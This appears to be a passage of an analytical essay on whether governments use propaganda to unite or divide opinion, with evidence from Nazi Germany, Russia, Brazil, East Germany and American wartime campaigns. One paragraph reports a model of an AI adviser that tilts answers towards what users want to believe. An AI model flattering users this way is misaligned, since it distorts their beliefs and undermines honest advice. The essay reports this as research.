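In March 1933 the new German government was close to the position that Kunievsky's lone ruler would choose. *1933 Election Campaign*, from German History in Documents and Images, records that the Nazi party had won 43.9 percent of the vote and needed the German National People's Party for a majority. Together the two parties had about 52 percent. Ten days after the election, Goebbels told the press that the government "will not be content with 52 per cent behind it" and would work to win over the other 48 (Goebbels 1933, *Two Speeches on the Tasks of the Reich Ministry for Public Enlightenment*). He did not consider neutrality enough and wanted to work on people "until they have capitulated to us".

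This government had a new and cheap means of persuasion in radio. Goebbels called it the most modern instrument for influencing the masses, put broadcasting under a single national station and arranged the mass production of a receiver that poor households could afford. If the single-ruler argument is right, cheaper persuasion should have made him more content with a narrow majority.

Goebbels's public statement of his aims is weak evidence, since few politicians would announce that they meant to keep the country divided, but his use of broadcasting fits it. He also gave a motive that the model leaves out. He believed that Germany had lost the First World War because it had failed to mobilise minds as well as materials. A government preparing its people for sacrifice needs their effort as well as their consent, so every additional supporter is useful, even after it has a majority. The "people"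 he meant to unite excluded Jews and others whom the regime persecuted, so this consolidation left a minority facing a hostile majority.

Elections offer a broader test of whether rulers want more than a bare majority. Simpser, in *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections*, documents widespread cheating by rulers who were sure to win anyway, which they would have no reason to do if a bare majority were all that mattered. An abstract of Simpser's earlier work, reproduced in *Electoral Fraud* (2009), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, reports that overwhelming margins are common in manipulated elections. Simpser's explanation is that a large margin makes the government look strong, and citizens, officials, businesses and rival politicians adjust their behaviour accordingly. Reuter and Szakonyi (2021), who summarise this literature, add that rulers can use fraud to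 signal to potential challengers that resistance is futile.

Seeking a big margin also has drawbacks. Higashijima's *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box* describes a trade-off in which rigging an election destroys some of the benefits of holding one, while too clean an election makes it hard to "win big". The dictator in this account still wants to win big and has to choose how to do it.

These findings concern votes, and a ruler can fake a 90 percent result without persuading anyone. Such a ruler might be happy for real opinion to stay divided as long as the official result looks impressive. So the electoral evidence can't show that autocrats want sincere agreement, but it does count against the premise that support beyond 50 percent is worthless to them.

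Kunievsky could reply that the model is about democracies, where policies do need a majority. But the single-ruler result assumes a government that needs a majority and has no rivals, and governments that need a majority usually have them. Parties that dominate for decades while winning reasonably honest elections come closest to meeting both conditions, but there are few of them. Goebbels's ambition makes more sense in the two-ruler version, because a government with 52 percent support whose opponents might return to power has good reason to build a majority too large for them to overturn.

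### The case that the Kremlin wants division

Russia is the most developed example on the other side. In *Divided Nation*, an article for the online journal Riddle, Alyukov argues that Kremlin propaganda aims to polarise Russians rather than persuade them. Alyukov writes that for about a decade state television has set citizens against each other with "wedge issues" such as ethnicity, religion and sexuality, which most Russians had not regarded as central to politics. State media also display their bias openly, which teaches viewers that all information is a weapon. Viewers then dismiss their opponents as dupes and stop talking to them.

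Another article in Riddle traces Putin's use of "divide and rule" to at least autumn 2007, when he spoke of people begging for scraps at foreign embassies. According to the article, he has waged a "cold civil war" inside the country since the protests of 2011 and 2012, labelling everyone who disagrees with him a traitor, and such rhetoric has become an integral part of government propaganda.

Alyukov's evidence on effects comes mainly from interviews by the Public Sociology Laboratory, a Russian research group. In the first four months of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the group interviewed nearly two hundred people whose views ranged from active support for the war to active criticism of it. Very few trusted state media blindly, and most people on both sides agreed that state media were manipulative. But many had stopped discussing politics with friends and relatives who disagreed with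 them, often because they thought those people had been brainwashed. A second set of interviews, over nine months, followed people who did not oppose the war. Many had at first tried both state and independent sources. The less politically engaged among them tended to give up on political news, while the more engaged fell back on pro-government outlets they knew to be biased.

The interviews are good evidence that people broke off conversations. They can't show how much propaganda contributed, because there was no comparison group and the state was prosecuting critics of the war at the same time. Alyukov acknowledges that repression, including a wave of denunciations, also silenced people. The claim about the Kremlin's aims is an inference from its broadcasts and their apparent effects.

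Even if the inference is right, this is a different kind of division from Kunievsky's. Russian television portrays a healthy "Putin's majority" opposed to a deviant minority. Alyukov writes that this leads some people to feign support and others to change their minds, to match what they think most people believe. A state that broadcasts this image is trying to make the government's side look as large as possible. If it succeeds, the disagreement index falls while hostility between the groups rises.

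"Divide and rule" often has the still narrower meaning of splitting the opposition. The Conversation's *How autocrats rig elections to stay in power* describes rulers who allow several parties to compete so that personal, ethnic or religious tensions will divide their opponents, who need not make up half the public. The clearest case of a government wanting to divide a population is in foreign policy. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* notes that a state trying to destabilise an adversary may seek polarisation for its own sake, but such a state doesn't have to govern the people it divides.

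Rulers may also care little about how opinion is distributed. In a review of how autocrats control information, Talgatova (2026) argues that they use censorship, bots, co-opted influencers and other tools for the same purpose, to distort the public's picture of reality. A public confused in this way could be either united or divided.

### Rival models

Other economists have modelled rulers who want as much support as they can get. In *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Gitmez and Sonin, 2023), a leader tries to maximise total support, less the cost of repression, and citizens know that the media are biased. State media always praise a good leader, and the leader decides how often they will praise a bad one. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the leader is good. If the media praise a bad leader one time in ten, hearing praise raises the citizen's belief to 87 percent. If they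 do so nine times in ten, it rises only to 43 percent. Heavier propaganda reaches more people with good news but convinces them less. Under harsher repression, frightened citizens will support the leader on weaker evidence, so the leader uses more propaganda.

This leader would gladly accept unanimity but can't simply create it through propaganda, because the audience discounts what it hears. Gitmez and Sonin also show that offering citizens different news sources doesn't help the leader if people choose their own source. Targeting individuals would help if the leader knew each citizen's attitudes and could keep citizens from seeing other messages, but sceptics in a dictatorship have good reason to hide what they think.

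In *A Price Theory of Propaganda*, Albrecht (2026) models politicians as offering jobs, public services and policy concessions in exchange for support. Propaganda makes compliance less distasteful, so politicians can offer less. In the model, a politician with a monopoly uses more propaganda than one who faces competition, partly because competitors can free-ride on messages that promote the regime as a whole.

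Historians could check one difference between these models and Kunievsky's. Only in Kunievsky's model would a ruler ever spend money to reduce support for a policy it is currently pursuing. Kunievsky gives no historical example of a government doing this, and Goebbels, starting from 52 percent support, set out to increase it.

Division may also arise without any ruler wanting it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI adviser whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off its user feels, so it tilts its answers towards what the user would like to believe. Users who understand this can correct for the tilt, though they learn less than they would from a neutral adviser. Those who don't understand it take the answers at face value, and their beliefs about facts drift apart along political lines. In *AI and Social Media*, by Acemoglu, Ozdaglar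 and Siderius, platforms' commercial motives have a similar effect, because AI recommendations that maximise engagement create echo chambers. Polarisation caused by AI would therefore not be enough to show that rulers planned it.

### What rulers want and what they get

Kunievsky says the paper is about the aims of those who persuade and does not study whether persuasion succeeds. But its argument depends heavily on the premise that persuasion always succeeds. If backlash is common, a ruler who seeks unanimity may end up with a divided country.

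It is also unclear how much AI lowers the cost of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI can be more persuasive than human experts in written conversations, and it warns that powerful actors could gain more influence over the public. This supports the premise of falling costs. But *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a paper on AI and online information, predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. The model's *k* is the cost of changing minds, which can fall much less than the cost of producing messages.

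How hard it is to shift opinion probably also depends on more than the distance it has to move. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) simulated debates in which 80 AI agents argued against the majority view among 200 other agents that stood in for people. Where the initial consensus was weak, as on capitalism, the AI agents won over many of the others. Where it was strong, as on feminism, they mostly made supporters neutral and won few converts. This is only suggestive, because no real people took part. If real publics behave the same way, though, a strong consensus is harder to break up than Kunievsky's formula implies. That would slow the lone ruler's drift towards an even split and make a rival's locks more secure.

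Nobody can infer a ruler's aim from the state of public opinion, either. Riddle's *Firehose of useless propaganda* reports polling by the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, on attitudes to Ukraine. Negative views reached 62 percent in late 2008, after Russia's war with Georgia and during a dispute over gas, and spiked again in the spring of 2014. Yet in November 2021, three months before the full-scale invasion, Russians were still divided, and 45 percent viewed Ukraine positively. That is close to the even split that Kunievsky's ruler would choose, but it could equally be the result of a campaign to turn everyone against Ukraine that had only partly succeeded.

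## What happens to opinion when one broadcaster has no rival

A government that wants the whole country behind it should do best with a broadcasting monopoly. Everyone hears the same account of events, and no one can switch to a station that suits them better. People who dislike the government rarely hear anyone make the case against it, and they can't easily tell how many others share their doubts.

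Because a monopoly usually covers the whole country, most of the measured evidence comes from places where a rival signal got in.

### When propaganda works

Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton argued in 1948 that propaganda through the mass media needs at least one of three things to succeed: no opposing message, an existing attitude to build on, or support from face-to-face contact. Their essay is reprinted in Schramm's *Mass Communications* (1960).

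Lazarsfeld and Merton called the absence of an opposing message "monopolization". Dictatorships impose it, but it also occurs elsewhere. They thought that American wartime radio owed much of its success to the near absence of counterpropaganda. In another of their examples, millions of American women could picture Kate Smith, an unmarried radio star with a six-figure income, as a hard-working mother who knew how to manage on $1,500 a year, because nobody set out to question that image. In election campaigns, by contrast, each party's propaganda largely neutralised the other's, and if both had stopped campaigning in the media, the result would probably have been much the same.

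"Canalization" means steering an attitude or habit that people already have. A toothpaste company only has to persuade Americans to change brands, because they already brush their teeth. Propaganda against racial prejudice has to change a deep-seated attitude, and Lazarsfeld and Merton thought that most of it had achieved little. If two groups start with different basic attitudes, a monopoly broadcaster that can only steer existing attitudes will probably move the group that already leans its way and leave the other where it was.

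Local groups often provided the face-to-face support, or "supplementation". Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest with a large radio following in 1930s America, had local organisations whose members listened to his talks together and then discussed them. By 1933 the Soviet Union had 55,000 reading rooms and clubs where local activists discussed the official line with readers. Few Soviet homes had a radio, so people there also often listened in groups.

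Lazarsfeld and Merton offered examples rather than measurements, and the dictatorships they cited met several of the conditions at once while also using force. They credited the Nazis' media monopoly with only "some part" in keeping control of the German people. They thought the movement's rise depended mainly on organised violence, rewards for conformity and local indoctrination, with the media reinforcing these.

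### Receiving a message and accepting it

The American political scientist John Zaller later developed a model that shows more exactly how a monopoly and a contest should differ. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he argued that a message changes someone's mind only if the person first receives it, meaning notices and understands it, and then accepts it:

chance of persuasion = chance of receiving × chance of accepting once received

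People who follow the news receive more political messages, but they are often less likely to accept them because they are better at spotting the ones that clash with their values. The Erie County study had found something similar in 1940. In a chapter that Schramm also reprinted, Lazarsfeld and his team report that even in the last twelve days of the campaign, about half the voters had not heard any of five major political talks on the radio. The people who listened and read most had already decided how to vote.

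Suppose a government announces a new policy that nobody has a view on yet. Half the public leans towards the government and half leans against it. People who lean towards it accept 80 percent of the government messages they receive, however closely they follow politics. People who lean against it accept fewer of those messages the more closely they follow politics. In the two-message case, an opposition broadcaster also sends an equally strong message against the policy, and for that message the two groups swap acceptance rates. People who accept both messages or neither have no view.

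| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving a message | Chance that government opponents accept it | One message: support among government side | One message: support among opponents | Two messages: support minus opposition, government side | Two messages: support minus opposition, opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 60% | 16% | 12% | +4 | −4 |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 40% | 20% | +20 | −20 |
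| High | 90% | 10% | 72% | 9% | +63 | −63 |

If the six groups are the same size, one message leads 28 percent of the public to support the policy, and nobody opposes it. With two messages, support and opposition are equal nationally, and the gap between the two sides is twice as wide at every level of attention. Among the most attentive, for example, it is 126 points rather than 63.

Even under a monopoly, there is a gap of 63 points among the most attentive, because well-informed opponents still recognise and reject the broadcaster's message. A monopoly can unite the public only if these opponents become easier to persuade. Zaller's account suggests why they might. People resist a message when they know that it conflicts with their values, and they often learn about the conflict from politicians and commentators they trust. A monopoly can keep those voices off the air. If attentive opponents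 then accepted 60 percent of what they heard instead of 10, 54 percent of them would support the policy and the gap would shrink from 63 points to 18.

The argument that a broadcaster without rivals unites opinion depends on how completely the state can remove the signals that prompt people to object. People who remember an earlier government, or who can talk to others in a trade union or a church, may still know what to reject.

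### Brazil's military government

Barbara Geddes and Zaller applied the model to Brazil in *Sources of Popular Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (1989). They used a survey from the early 1970s, when a military government censored the press and imprisoned and tortured its opponents. They reasoned that if official messages dominated the media, the most persuaded people should be those who followed politics closely enough to absorb the messages but not closely enough to resist them.

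Support for the government's policies peaked among Brazilians in the broad middle range of political awareness. The least aware had taken in little of the official line, while the most aware had taken in plenty but were more likely to reject it.

In the invented table, this hump appears only among people who lean against the government. It would also appear in the whole population if the best-informed people leaned heavily against the government. With the table's numbers, more than two-thirds of the best-informed would have to lean that way while the other groups stayed evenly split.

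The Brazilian result fits the prediction of Zaller's model, but it comes from a single survey. Awareness tends to rise with education, income and city life, and Brazil's economy was booming, so moderately aware people may have approved of the government because they were doing well. Every region had official media, so none could serve as a comparison. The survey also can't show whether opinion had become more or less divided since the military took power. It does suggest that a monopoly can win over a large middle group while an informed minority remains unconvinced, a pattern that may look like consensus in national survey figures.

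### Western television in East Germany

East Germany offers a better comparison, because its monopoly survived in only part of the country. The state ran all domestic television, but by the 1980s between 85 and 90 percent of East Germans regularly watched West German channels. These channels were in German and covered East German politics closely. The main exception was the district of Dresden in the south-east, where distance and terrain blocked most of the signal.

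Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this accident of geography to test the common view that Western television undermined communist rule. They used a once-secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in eight districts. The state's Central Institute for Youth Research ran the survey between November 1988 and February 1989, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. Respondents filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups, and the researchers collected the forms in a sealed urn. In Dresden, 64 percent said they never watched West German television, against 2 percent in the other districts.

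The survey asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 4, that they were convinced Marxist-Leninists, felt closely attached to East Germany, and thought political power was used in ways that matched their views. People who watched Western television gave much the same answers as people who didn't. But discontented East Germans may have been keener to watch, which would hide any increase in support for the regime that watching caused. Kern and Hainmueller therefore relied on the difference in viewing that came from living in or outside Dresden. After allowing for differences in background, they estimated that Western television raised agreement with the three statements by 0.19 to 0.26 points.

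The most likely reason is that people watched Western television for fun. Access to Western channels raised young people's satisfaction with their leisure options by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Kern and Hainmueller also considered whether reports of crime and unemployment had made viewers like the West less. Attachment to West Germany was lower among people with access, but by less than 0.2 points, and the difference wasn't quite statistically significant.

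Applications to emigrate follow the same pattern. People could lose their jobs for applying, so it was a riskier way to show discontent than answering a survey. In 1988 people in the Dresden district filed 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, more than twice the average for the eight districts. Within the district, counties without a Western signal averaged 6.0 applications per 1,000 residents from 1985 to 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception.

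East German officials noticed this effect too. When the authorities wanted to remove an illegal satellite dish in the town of Weissenberg, the mayor and local party officials replied that residents had become "much more content" since it went up and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. These officials wanted to keep the dish, so they had a motive to say this. But the Politburo, the country's top decision-making body, lifted nearly all restrictions on private dishes in August 1988.

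The study's weak point is its main comparison, which sets one district against seven, so anything else peculiar to Dresden could distort the result. Kern and Hainmueller found that Dresden looked ordinary on 24 social and economic indicators and in the 1946 state elections, before television arrived. East Germans moved between counties only about once in a lifetime, so few can have moved for better reception. A 1984 survey gave a similar result when Kern and Hainmueller replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a north-eastern town with poor reception, although only 167 respondents lived there. None of this shows how older East Germans reacted, because the institute was not allowed to survey them.

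Kern and Hainmueller also did not measure the spread of opinion. Between 64 and 78 percent of respondents agreed with each statement, so if Western television turned some critics into supporters, it would have lowered the disagreement index, and losing the monopoly would have consolidated opinion behind the regime. But average support would also have risen if loyal viewers had become more enthusiastic while critics kept their views, and that would have widened the spread.

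Either way, the result complicates Lazarsfeld and Merton's first condition. A rival channel ends a broadcasting monopoly as soon as people can receive it, but it effectively counters the broadcaster's message only if its political content outweighs whatever else people get from it.

### Independent television in Russia

NTV, the independent channel in Russia's 1999 election, supplied a counter-message by campaigning openly against Unity, the party allied with Vladimir Putin. This reduced Unity's vote where people could receive the signal. In survey data on individuals, Enikolopov and colleagues found that people who watched NTV were more likely to vote for opposition parties, even after allowing for how they had intended to vote a month earlier. This makes it less likely that the result arose only because opposition voters chose an opposition channel. The effect was larger among retired people,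 who watched much more television than people with jobs.

NTV had less influence on people who knew a lot about politics, whereas in Brazil the least aware had been among the hardest to reach. Zaller's model can accommodate both results. Television takes little effort to follow, and an election campaign is hard to miss. If everyone in the invented table had a 90 percent chance of receiving the government's message, it would persuade 54 percent of the least attentive opponents, 36 percent of the middle group and 9 percent of the most attentive.

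The NTV study reports votes and turnout, but not how far apart Russians' views were. One could compute a disagreement index by treating the election as a vote for or against Unity, but this would be a poor measure of polarisation because it puts Communists and free-market liberals in the same camp. Unity won about 23 percent nationally, and NTV cut its vote by 8.9 percentage points, which implies roughly 30 percent in areas without the channel and 21 percent in areas with it. The index would therefore be lower in areas with NTV, at about 0.17 instead of 0.21.

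NTV kept criticising Putin after he became president in 2000. The state-controlled gas company Gazprom then took over the channel, which became reliably pro-government. By 2016, TV Rain was the only independent television channel in Russia still covering the news. It was available online behind a paywall, which made a direct experiment possible. Shortly before that year's parliamentary election, Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy*, gave randomly chosen cities and individuals free access to the channel and tested whether the effect depended on earlier support for the ruling party, United Russia.

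The first experiment covered 42 medium-sized cities. Fifteen of them received a month's free access and an advertising campaign on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, and five received free access alone. On average, the combined offer had no clear effect on the vote for United Russia, the ruling party, but it moved districts that already differed further apart. The party's vote rose in districts where more than 20 percent of registered voters had backed it in 2011, and fell where fewer than 11 percent had.

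Extra viewing alone can hardly explain such large estimated effects. The campaign raised traffic to TV Rain's website by 11 percent, and about 1.1 percent of the population had been visiting each day. If visitors rose in line with traffic, the site gained roughly one extra visitor a day for every 800 inhabitants. Yet where 25 in every 100 registered voters had voted for United Russia in 2011, the estimates imply about 8 additional votes per 100 in 2016. Enikolopov and colleagues acknowledge that people may have reacted to the adverts themselves, which appeared about six times per registered VKontakte user, or to the arguments in the comments beneath them. Ballot stuffing and pressure on voters also affected Russian results, though the researchers excluded the worst areas and adjusted for one sign of fraud. I therefore put more weight on the direction of the result than on its size.

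The second experiment followed individuals. Interviewers telephoned 1,211 internet users in 12 cities that had served as controls in the first experiment, asked how they planned to vote, and sent two-thirds of them a free subscription. After the election they managed to re-interview 483. The estimated effect of the offer on the chance of voting for United Russia depended on where people got their news:

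| Main sources of news | People who had planned to vote for United Russia | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Social media among them | +33 points | −3 points |
| Traditional media only | −30 points | −24 points |

Among people who used social media for news, the offer widened the distance between the two groups by 36 points, almost entirely because the party's supporters became more likely to turn out and vote for it. The 3-point fall among non-supporters is too small to distinguish from zero, and they barely took up the channel, so the experiment can't show how watching it would have affected them. Among people who relied on traditional media, both groups shifted against the ruling party by similar amounts.

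These estimates are imprecise too. The average fall among users of traditional media was 25 points, with a margin of error from about 11 to 39. Only about 14 percent of those offered a subscription started watching because of it, so new viewers can't easily account for the whole change. Enikolopov and colleagues also tried to establish whether social media caused the difference or merely attracted a different kind of person. The result held when they reweighted the sample by age, education and other recorded traits, but unrecorded traits could still explain it.

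The experiments, registered as *Polarize and Rule* (Enikolopov 2025), suggest a reason for an autocrat to tolerate critical media online while controlling television. If critical news mobilises loyal voters as well as opponents, it does the ruler little harm. This ruler gains from higher turnout among supporters and, unlike the ruler in Kunievsky's model, does not need opinion to be evenly split.

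Russia closed almost all its remaining independent media in March 2022, but this did not restore a full monopoly. CEPA, an American think tank, estimates that independent outlets reach 17 to 25 million people in Russia each month, including 6 to 8 million habitual users. These figures show that a counter-message is available, but they do not show whether it changes anyone's mind, and many of the habitual users probably opposed the government already.

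### Monopolies that carried both sides

Some monopolies were public-service broadcasters rather than propaganda operations. They had a duty to serve the whole public, usually with some requirement of political balance. The early BBC was one, and Denmark, Norway and Sweden each had a single national television broadcaster of this kind until around the end of the 1980s. Governments could still influence them. During the General Strike of 1926, the BBC refused to let the Labour leader, Ramsay MacDonald, speak on air. For years after the Second World War, it avoided discussing any issue that Parliament was due to debate within the next fortnight. But in normal times, opposing parties could reach the same audience through the same channel.

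In Zaller's terms, a monopoly broadcaster with balanced coverage carries both sides' messages. It should therefore unite people behind the government less than a propaganda monopoly would. It might still keep their opinions closer together than a market with many channels would, because its viewers can't choose to hear only their own side.

In *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Markus Prior argued that when Americans had only a few channels, many who preferred entertainment watched the evening news because little else was on. Cable let them watch something else. These viewers tended to have weak party loyalties, and they became less likely to vote. The remaining electorate was more partisan, so voters could become more polarised without anyone changing their mind.

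For decades, three networks with similar news programmes dominated American television, though none had a monopoly. Television reached different places at different times, partly because the government stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952. In *Media and Polarization* (2013), Filipe Campante and Daniel Hojman used this staggered arrival to study television's political effects. They found that it lowered turnout and made members of the House of Representatives less ideologically extreme, judging by their votes in Congress.

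Campante and Hojman considered whether television had changed citizens' views or changed which citizens voted. If it had mainly driven uninterested moderates away from the polls, the remaining voters would have been more partisan and representatives should have moved away from the centre. Representatives moved towards the centre, so Campante and Hojman infer that television had made citizens' own views more moderate. This is the best evidence that few-channel television can reduce polarisation, but they measured politicians directly and inferred the convergence among the public.

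Italy shows what can happen when a public monopoly ends. Silvio Berlusconi's commercial channels spread across the country in the early 1980s and broke the state broadcaster RAI's hold on television. At first they showed almost no news. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), found that places with earlier access gave Berlusconi's party more votes when he entered politics in 1994. The advantage lasted for five elections. By the 2000s he had so much influence over Italian television that new digital channels were the outside competition. Enikolopov and colleagues cite a study in which the arrival of these channels cut his vote by about as much as NTV had cut Unity's.

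Both Italian studies measured votes for one side, and neither tested whether Italians' opinions moved further apart. The same gap exists for Britain and Scandinavia. Commercial television reached British regions one after another from 1955, which could serve as a natural experiment on the end of the BBC's monopoly, but no published study appears to have used it to measure how divided political opinion was.

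## Wartime campaigns: separating the effect of propaganda from the effect of the war

A government at war can come close to a monopoly on political messages even if it owns no broadcasting stations. It censors military news, opposition parties often stop criticizing it, and most newspapers and cinemas carry the official case. If opinion then converges, propaganda may be the cause, but opinion might also have converged without it. The country may have been attacked, millions of families have someone in uniform, and dissent may be a crime.

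### The Committee on Public Information

Woodrow Wilson won re-election in November 1916 as the president who had kept the United States out of the war. Five months later his government had to persuade the public to support the war. *Propaganda at Home (USA)* (Wells, 2014) describes the nation as divided and sceptical. Wilson chose George Creel, a journalist and long-time supporter, to lead this effort as chairman of the Committee on Public Information.

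In its final report, the Committee on Public Information (1920) said it had distributed 75 million pamphlets to Americans, issued about 6,000 press releases, produced 1,438 drawings for posters and similar material, and published an official daily newspaper with a circulation of 100,000. It also made feature films and staged war exhibitions.

Its most original channel was the Four Minute Men, volunteers who spoke in cinemas while the projectionist changed reels. Officials in Washington chose the topic and sent out a bulletin with arguments and a sample speech, and each volunteer then wrote his own version. Audiences therefore heard the government's argument from a local man they might know. The scheme later spread to churches, union halls, lumber camps and schools, where children competed to give the best speech.

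The committee also adapted its work to particular audiences, with separate bureaus for Polish, Italian, Hungarian, German and other immigrant communities. Several hundred volunteer translators supplied articles to the foreign-language press. Bulletins reproduced by the teaching site History Matters describe Yiddish speakers who reached about 25,000 people a week in New York theatres, and a Sioux speaker in South Dakota who worked mainly among his own people. The committee varied the language and the speaker much more than the argument, and it targeted whole communities rather than individuals, although Creel boasted that each speech was "aimed as a rifle is aimed".

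Creel told Wilson that the committee had dealt in "expression, not suppression". Other parts of the government suppressed dissent. The Espionage and Sedition Acts made much criticism of the war a crime, and the Post Office could bar a newspaper from the mail. Eugene Debs, who had run for president four times as a Socialist, was sentenced to ten years in prison for a speech he gave in June 1918. Wells writes that most of the press censored itself, with the threat of prosecution always in the background.

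Some of the persuasion was close to a threat. A sample speech from October 1917 told cinema audiences that a German spy was among them, and ended by warning them not to let the spy report that they were slackers. In April 1918 a mob in Illinois accused Robert Prager, a German immigrant, of disloyalty and lynched him. No one can say how much the committee's work contributed to such violence, but its campaign for national unity clearly did not protect German-Americans from their neighbours.

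### What Creel's figures count

Sources disagree about how many speeches the Four Minute Men gave. History Matters reports more than 7.5 million, and SourceWatch's *Committee on Public Information* reports exactly 7,555,190. The official report and Creel's memoir, *How We Advertised America*, both have 755,190, so the larger number looks like a copying error that added a 5. Creel's audience figure also fits the smaller number better. He claimed 314,454,514 listeners, or about 416 per speech if there were 755,190 speeches. The larger number would make the average about 42, which would be very low for speeches given mostly in cinemas.

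The smaller number is also partly an estimate. Local branches reported 505,190 speeches, and Creel's staff added round estimates of 70,000 for the early campaigns and 180,000 for the last ones. They calculated the audience figure the same way, adding an estimated 112 million listeners to the 202 million reported. Many people must have been counted more than once, since the country had only about 110 million inhabitants.

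Estimates of the committee's size vary even more. Wells reports an estimate of 150,000 employees at its peak. Brown (2014), in *The Committee on Public Informations*, gives Creel's claim of 150,000 men and women alongside counts of 250 and 215. The committee spent about $7.3 million in total, less than $50 for each of 150,000 people, so Creel must have been including volunteers.

These figures all describe what the committee sent out. Wells concludes that it unified the nation in the short term, and quotes Creel's description of Americans as "one white-hot mass". But Creel was not a neutral witness, and there were no scientific opinion polls. One of the few tests of opinion from the period points to continuing division. In November 1917, seven months into the campaign, Morris Hillquit ran for mayor of New York as an anti-war Socialist and won about 22 percent of the vote, several times the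 party's share four years earlier.

### Why soldiers and bond sales don't show a change of mind

Defenders of the campaign could point to how Americans behaved. The United States raised an army of about four million men, and at least 23 million Americans subscribed to Liberty bonds, the loans that helped pay for the war.

Most of the soldiers were conscripts. The first Four Minute Men bulletin, in May 1917, promoted the draft, so the government was already preparing to compel men to serve when it began trying to persuade them. A man who reported for duty might have believed in the war or just wanted to avoid prison, so the number who served is a poor measure of support. The number who failed to report when called or deserted, more than 300,000, is no better as a measure of opposition, since people also evade a draft out of fear or because their families need them.

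Bond buyers had more choice, but they had plenty of reasons to buy besides patriotism. Kang and Rockoff (2006), in *Capitalizing Patriotism*, found that the bonds paid nearly as much as comparable tax-exempt municipal bonds, and that the first issue was also exempt from income tax. Buyers could pay in instalments, and they faced strong social pressure. When a federal official learned that six men who had obtained a bank charter had bought only $200 of bonds between them, the government revoked the charter. Although millions of ordinary people bought bonds, Kang and Rockoff estimate that institutions and very wealthy individuals bought about 92 percent of the bonds by value.

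Kang and Rockoff used the Armistice of November 1918 as a test. If patriotism had kept people holding bonds they would otherwise have sold, some should have sold once the war was over, and yields should have risen. The propaganda ended too, because the committee stopped its domestic work within a day of the Armistice. Yields stayed remarkably steady for the next year. The largest change they attributed to the Armistice in their regressions was 0.23 percentage points, and most estimates were smaller.

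This is good evidence that investors gave up very little income for their country. It is weaker evidence about opinion, because someone can support a war wholeheartedly and still expect a fair return on a loan. The price of a bond also depends on the investors who are closest to selling, and most of the money belonged to people and institutions who knew the market well. Neither the sales figures nor the steady yields can show whether the campaign changed minds.

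The causal studies of the bond drives concern what happened to the buyers afterwards. Hilt and Rahn (2018), in *Financial Asset Ownership and Political Partisanship*, found that counties where more people owned Liberty bonds turned against the Democrats, Wilson's party, in the presidential elections of 1920 and 1924. Counties that bought many bonds may have differed in other ways, so Hilt and Rahn also used the influenza epidemic that struck during the fourth bond drive, in autumn 1918. They predicted the epidemic's severity in each county and used these predictions to isolate differences in bond buying unrelated to politics.

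VoxEU's *The ownership society and voting behaviour* describes the result as an electoral backlash, but bond owners seem to have been reacting to bond prices rather than rejecting the message they had heard. Prices fell before the 1920 election, while a Democrat was president, and recovered under a Republican. *'Invest!'* (Brunet, Hilt and Jaremski, 2025) finds a more lasting effect on saving, and estimates that about 20 percent fewer households would have owned stocks in the late 1960s without the drives. In separate work on the Second World War, the same researchers conclude that savings bonds made Americans more sensitive to post-war inflation, which helped the Republicans in the 1950s. The bond campaigns therefore had measurable political effects through people's savings, but none of these studies measured support for the war.

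### What soldiers learned from *The Battle of Britain*

In the Second World War the US army tested its own propaganda. General George Marshall, the chief of staff, wanted recruits to know why they were fighting, and the Hollywood director Frank Capra made seven films for them called *Why We Fight*. A team led by the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland ran experiments on the films. Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield published the results in 1949 as *Experiments on Mass Communication*.

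Their most detailed study was of *The Battle of Britain*, a film about the air campaign of 1940, and involved several thousand men in training at two camps. Some companies saw the film as part of their normal training and others didn't. About a week later, both groups filled in anonymous questionnaires, which the researchers presented as a general army survey so that nobody would connect them with the film. The men at one camp had also answered a questionnaire beforehand, but those at the other had not, in case an earlier questionnaire made men watch the film differently.

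The final column below gives the persuasion rate, assuming no backlash. It is easy to calculate here because everyone in the film group saw the film.

| Answer | Without film | With film | Difference | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The RAF protected its planes on the ground by scattering them around its airfields | 21% | 78% | 57 points | 72% |
| Germany's heavy bombing was an attempt to invade and conquer Britain | 43% | 58% | 15 points | 26% |
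| The Allies should insist on unconditional surrender | 60% | 62% | 2 points | 5% |
| Would choose to serve overseas | 38% | 41% | 3 points | 5% |

The film was excellent at teaching facts and fairly good at changing how men interpreted events, but it did almost nothing to increase their willingness to fight. A summary published by the Social Science Research Council in June 1949 reports the same pattern for all the orientation films the team studied.

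Hovland and his colleagues considered several explanations. The recruits had already heard the case for the war as civilians, so one more film had little to add. A fifty-minute film may be too short to change a basic attitude. A recruit may accept every argument for the war and still not want to die in it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the recruits had already absorbed the message, propaganda as a whole might have had a large effect even though this film had little.

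The 15-point change in opinion barely affected the disagreement index, which went from 0.245 to 0.244, because support started just below an even split and ended just above one. But there are signs that the films changed the distance between groups. Men who scored higher on the army's aptitude test, or who had more schooling, learned more facts. According to the Social Science Research Council, these more able men also changed their opinions more when they had already been more likely to hold the belief. On those questions, the film probably widened an existing gap. On some others, the less able men changed more.

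### Opinions that grew after the film

The team also tested whether the message needed time to take effect by questioning some men five days after the film and others nine weeks after. By nine weeks, the gain in factual knowledge had fallen by about half. Some changes in opinion had also faded, but others had grown.

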